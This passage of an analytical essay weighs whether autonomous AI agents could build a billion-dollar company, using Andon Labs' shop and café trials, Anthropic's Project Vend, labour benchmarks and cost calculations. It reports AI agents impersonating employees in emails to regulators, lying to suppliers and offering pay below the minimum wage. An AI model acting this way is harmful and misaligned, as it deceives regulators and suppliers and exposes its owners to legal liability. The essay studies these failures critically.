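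The shop did little to attract customers. In The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a visitor in April describes empty front windows and no sign outside. Inside were four copies of a book about mushrooms, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four and many candles, none with a price tag. *When an AI agent opens a new store*, an early account on a retail blog, reports total revenue of $2,000. In it, Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says Luna could do each task individually, but that "maybe there's something more strategic" missing.

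The shop had not obviously improved by September. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that it had no customers, had nothing useful for sale and was "losing money fast".

Andon Labs gave another agent, Mona, a café in Stockholm, which started better. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks. Rent, wages and ingredients still had to be paid for out of that revenue, and Mona wasted some of the ingredients. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.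 The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

Both businesses were still losing money in mid-September, when technews blamed high rents and the cost of human staff. The losses don't prove that a person with the same $100,000 would have done better, because many new shops run by people also lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs had no comparable human-run shop to measure against. But both businesses attracted press coverage because an AI ran them, and if AI-run shops became common, new ones would have to find customers without that help.

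Huang's example of a simple web app suits an agent better than a shop does, because the app needs no rented premises or inventory. But it still has to attract customers, and Andon Market shows that an agent can stock a shop without giving people a reason to visit.

### Building and managing a team

Agents can already hire people. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other founder, says the businesses have no human "decision-makers", though people still do the physical work. The lead agent also has a team of agents that handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages.

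Managing people is harder than hiring them because it requires consistency over months. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many human managers would have fired the employee sooner. But Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it. Employees can't know which rules will apply next week if their manager forgets them.

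Adding an AI boss did not solve the problem in Project Vend. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, to put more pressure on it to perform. Cash set sales targets and was meant to curb discounts and free items. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same model, so Cash had many of Claudius's weaknesses. A second worker agent, which only designed and ordered merchandise, was more useful because its job was clearly separate.

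Huang's description of his own job shows how much more management a big company needs. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that more than 60 people report to him directly, and that he spends months preparing employees, directors and partners for a decision before he announces it. Putting CUDA on Nvidia's gaming cards raised the cost of each card by half when the company's gross margin was 35%. Nvidia's market value fell from perhaps $7 billion to about $1.5 billion, and Huang had to keep the board's support during the decade the investment took to pay off. No agent has had to stick to an unpopular plan for even a year in a trial.

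### Innovating and doing skilled work

A technology company also has to make something worth buying. Two broader tests measure whether agents can do the kind of skilled work this requires.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge their work to be at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index*, the October 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The increase over those 13 months is among the best evidence that agents are becoming able to do paid work.

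Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested agents on its own staff's work. In the first round, summarised by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The group wanted to judge AI as it judges employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models for the test.

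*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, in which Fable 5.2 reached 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

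The last weakness matters a great deal to anyone who wants to leave an agent in charge. Suppose launching a company takes ten projects like those in the Remote Labor Index, and an agent has a 41.3% chance of succeeding at each. If the results are independent, it will complete all ten about once in 7,000 tries. If it can make five attempts at each project and always recognises a good one, its chance of completing all ten rises to about 49%.

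An agent that fails at a project once will often fail at it again, so real failures are not independent. Even so, the example shows that judging work can matter as much as producing it. A freelancer's client decides what to make and rejects bad work. The head of a company has to do both without a client, and may not learn for months whether the decision was right.

A model can also rank high on projects but lower on running a business. Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first in Epoch's October round but finished its year of Vending-Bench with $5,422, about a third of Astra's balance.

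### Signing, owning and being liable

An AI agent cannot meet the legal requirements for starting and running a company on its own. American law lets software make contracts for the person or company that uses it, but the user takes on the obligations. Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, requires every director of a corporation to be human. Banks also have to identify the people who own or control a company before opening an account for it.

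Andon Labs did what its agents couldn't, such as signing the café's lease before handing the business to Mona. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says the agent controls a bank account, purchasing and hiring, among other things, but can't create accounts on some websites. Anthropic was more cautious with Claudius, which had to ask a human to make each purchase.

These rules alone don't prove Huang wrong, because Fridman's definition allowed humans on the team, and an owner could sign whatever the agent proposed without making any of the decisions. But an owner who is liable for the agent's decisions has good reason to check them.

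The trials give examples of what the owner might find. In Stockholm, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. In San Francisco, Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree a price for onions months in advance, until a staff member told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to recruit a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Human colleagues caught the last two mistakes before they caused harm.

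An owner who doesn't review the contracts, pay and letters to regulators accepts unknown liabilities, but reviewing them is a large part of a manager's job. Those liabilities may be tolerable for a vending machine, but a billion-dollar company would have far more customers, employees and regulators who could sue.

### Has anyone built such a company?

Gil Luria, the analyst who explained the market's reaction to Huang's September post, thought Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company. But he told Roytburg that "it's a hypothetical" until somebody points to one that a single person built with an AI model, or that an agent built alone.

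A person who uses AI to write code and answer customers still chooses the product and can stop when something goes wrong, which is very different from an AI agent running the company itself. Base44, a service that builds apps from written descriptions, is a well-known example from 2025 of a person using AI this way. Maor Shlomo started it alone, and the website company Wix bought it about six months later for roughly $80 million, when it had a handful of employees. The sale is good evidence that AI lets a skilled founder move quickly, but a human founded the company, and the price was less than a tenth of Fridman's threshold.

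A small staff also proves little about AI. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, long before agents could write software. To show that an agent had built a company, the company's owner would need to publish its accounts and a record of who, including any contractors, made the main decisions. Andon Labs' businesses, which lose money, come closest to that kind of openness.

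Huang's only real-world evidence was his remark that people in China were sending their claws out to find work. He named nobody and gave no earnings figures. The queues to install OpenClaw in Beijing and Shenzhen show that many people wanted such an agent, but they don't show whether the agents found any work.

Agents can trade. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings in an internal company market without needing anyone to approve the deals. However, the employees supplied the goods and had already agreed to take part.

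### Could one of many cheap attempts succeed?

Huang's best argument is that agents are cheap enough to be worth running even if almost all of them fail. A human founder may give years to one company, but an investor with enough money could start 100,000 agents at once, close the failures and keep the single success, even if the typical agent was a poor manager.

If each attempt has a chance p of producing a billion-dollar company, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

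1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a small chance p of success, an even chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p attempts, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p. Vending-Bench gives a rough idea of the cost. Running a simulated business for a year cost between $104 and $810 in fees for the three models with published costs. With hosting and other small expenses, an attempt might cost $1,000.

| Assumed chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Cost | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost |
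|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | $6.9 million | 30,000 | $30 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | $69 million | 300,000 | $300 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 690,000 | $690 million | 3 million | $3 billion |

At $1,000 an attempt, an investor would break even on average if one attempt in a million produced a company they could sell for $1 billion. A higher success rate would be profitable, which makes Huang's idea sound much less absurd than his 50-cent app did.

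Nobody knows how likely an agent is to succeed. Aileen Lee, the investor who coined the term "unicorn" for billion-dollar start-ups, estimated in 2013 that about 0.07% of American software start-ups with venture capital, or one in 1,400, had become one. But those companies had human founders, millions of dollars and investors who had already rejected most other start-ups. The chance for an unsupervised agent with $1,000 is probably far lower, and even one in 100,000 may be too high.

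The assumed cost is also too low for most products because it excludes advertising. If each app needed $10,000 of advertising, every figure in the cost columns would be 11 times as high. Supervision would add more, since one hour of human attention for each of 690,000 attempts would occupy about 345 people for a year.

More fundamentally, the attempts would not be independent. Epoch found that models tend to reuse existing ideas, so 100,000 copies of one model might propose only 1,000 different apps. If each different app had a one-in-100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 1%, compared with 63% for 100,000 different apps. An investor could vary the models and instructions but would still pay for many near-duplicates.

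Competition would reduce the odds further. Suppose only ten new apps a year can become worth a billion dollars, however many are launched. With 100,000 attempts, each has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the method works and other investors copy it until there are ten million attempts, the chance falls to one in a million. The investors would then spend a total of $10 billion to create companies worth $10 billion, and on average they would break even. The agents that succeed would probably have an advantage the others lack, such as exclusive data or a famous owner.

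If an agent can build a popular app in a day without help, another agent can copy it in a day and charge less. Successful technology companies usually protect themselves with something slower to copy, such as a large network of users, a trusted name or, in Nvidia's case, two decades of software. An app might gain a network of users quickly enough, as Instagram did, but not if people abandon it after two months.

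Finally, the failures would affect other people. Hundreds of thousands of agents under pressure to make money would negotiate with real suppliers, and most of the models in Andon Labs' September comparison lied to their suppliers. If one attempt in 1,000 led to a $50,000 legal claim, 690,000 attempts would add about $35 million to the investor's costs, in addition to the harm to the people cheated.

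In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the system behind its own shops. Pion gives an agent email, a phone, a browser and banking so that it can run an existing business or start a new one. According to technews, Andon Labs accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses would cause more accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first. Huang's argument lacks a figure for how many agent-run businesses make a profit and how many fail, which Pion could let researchers count.
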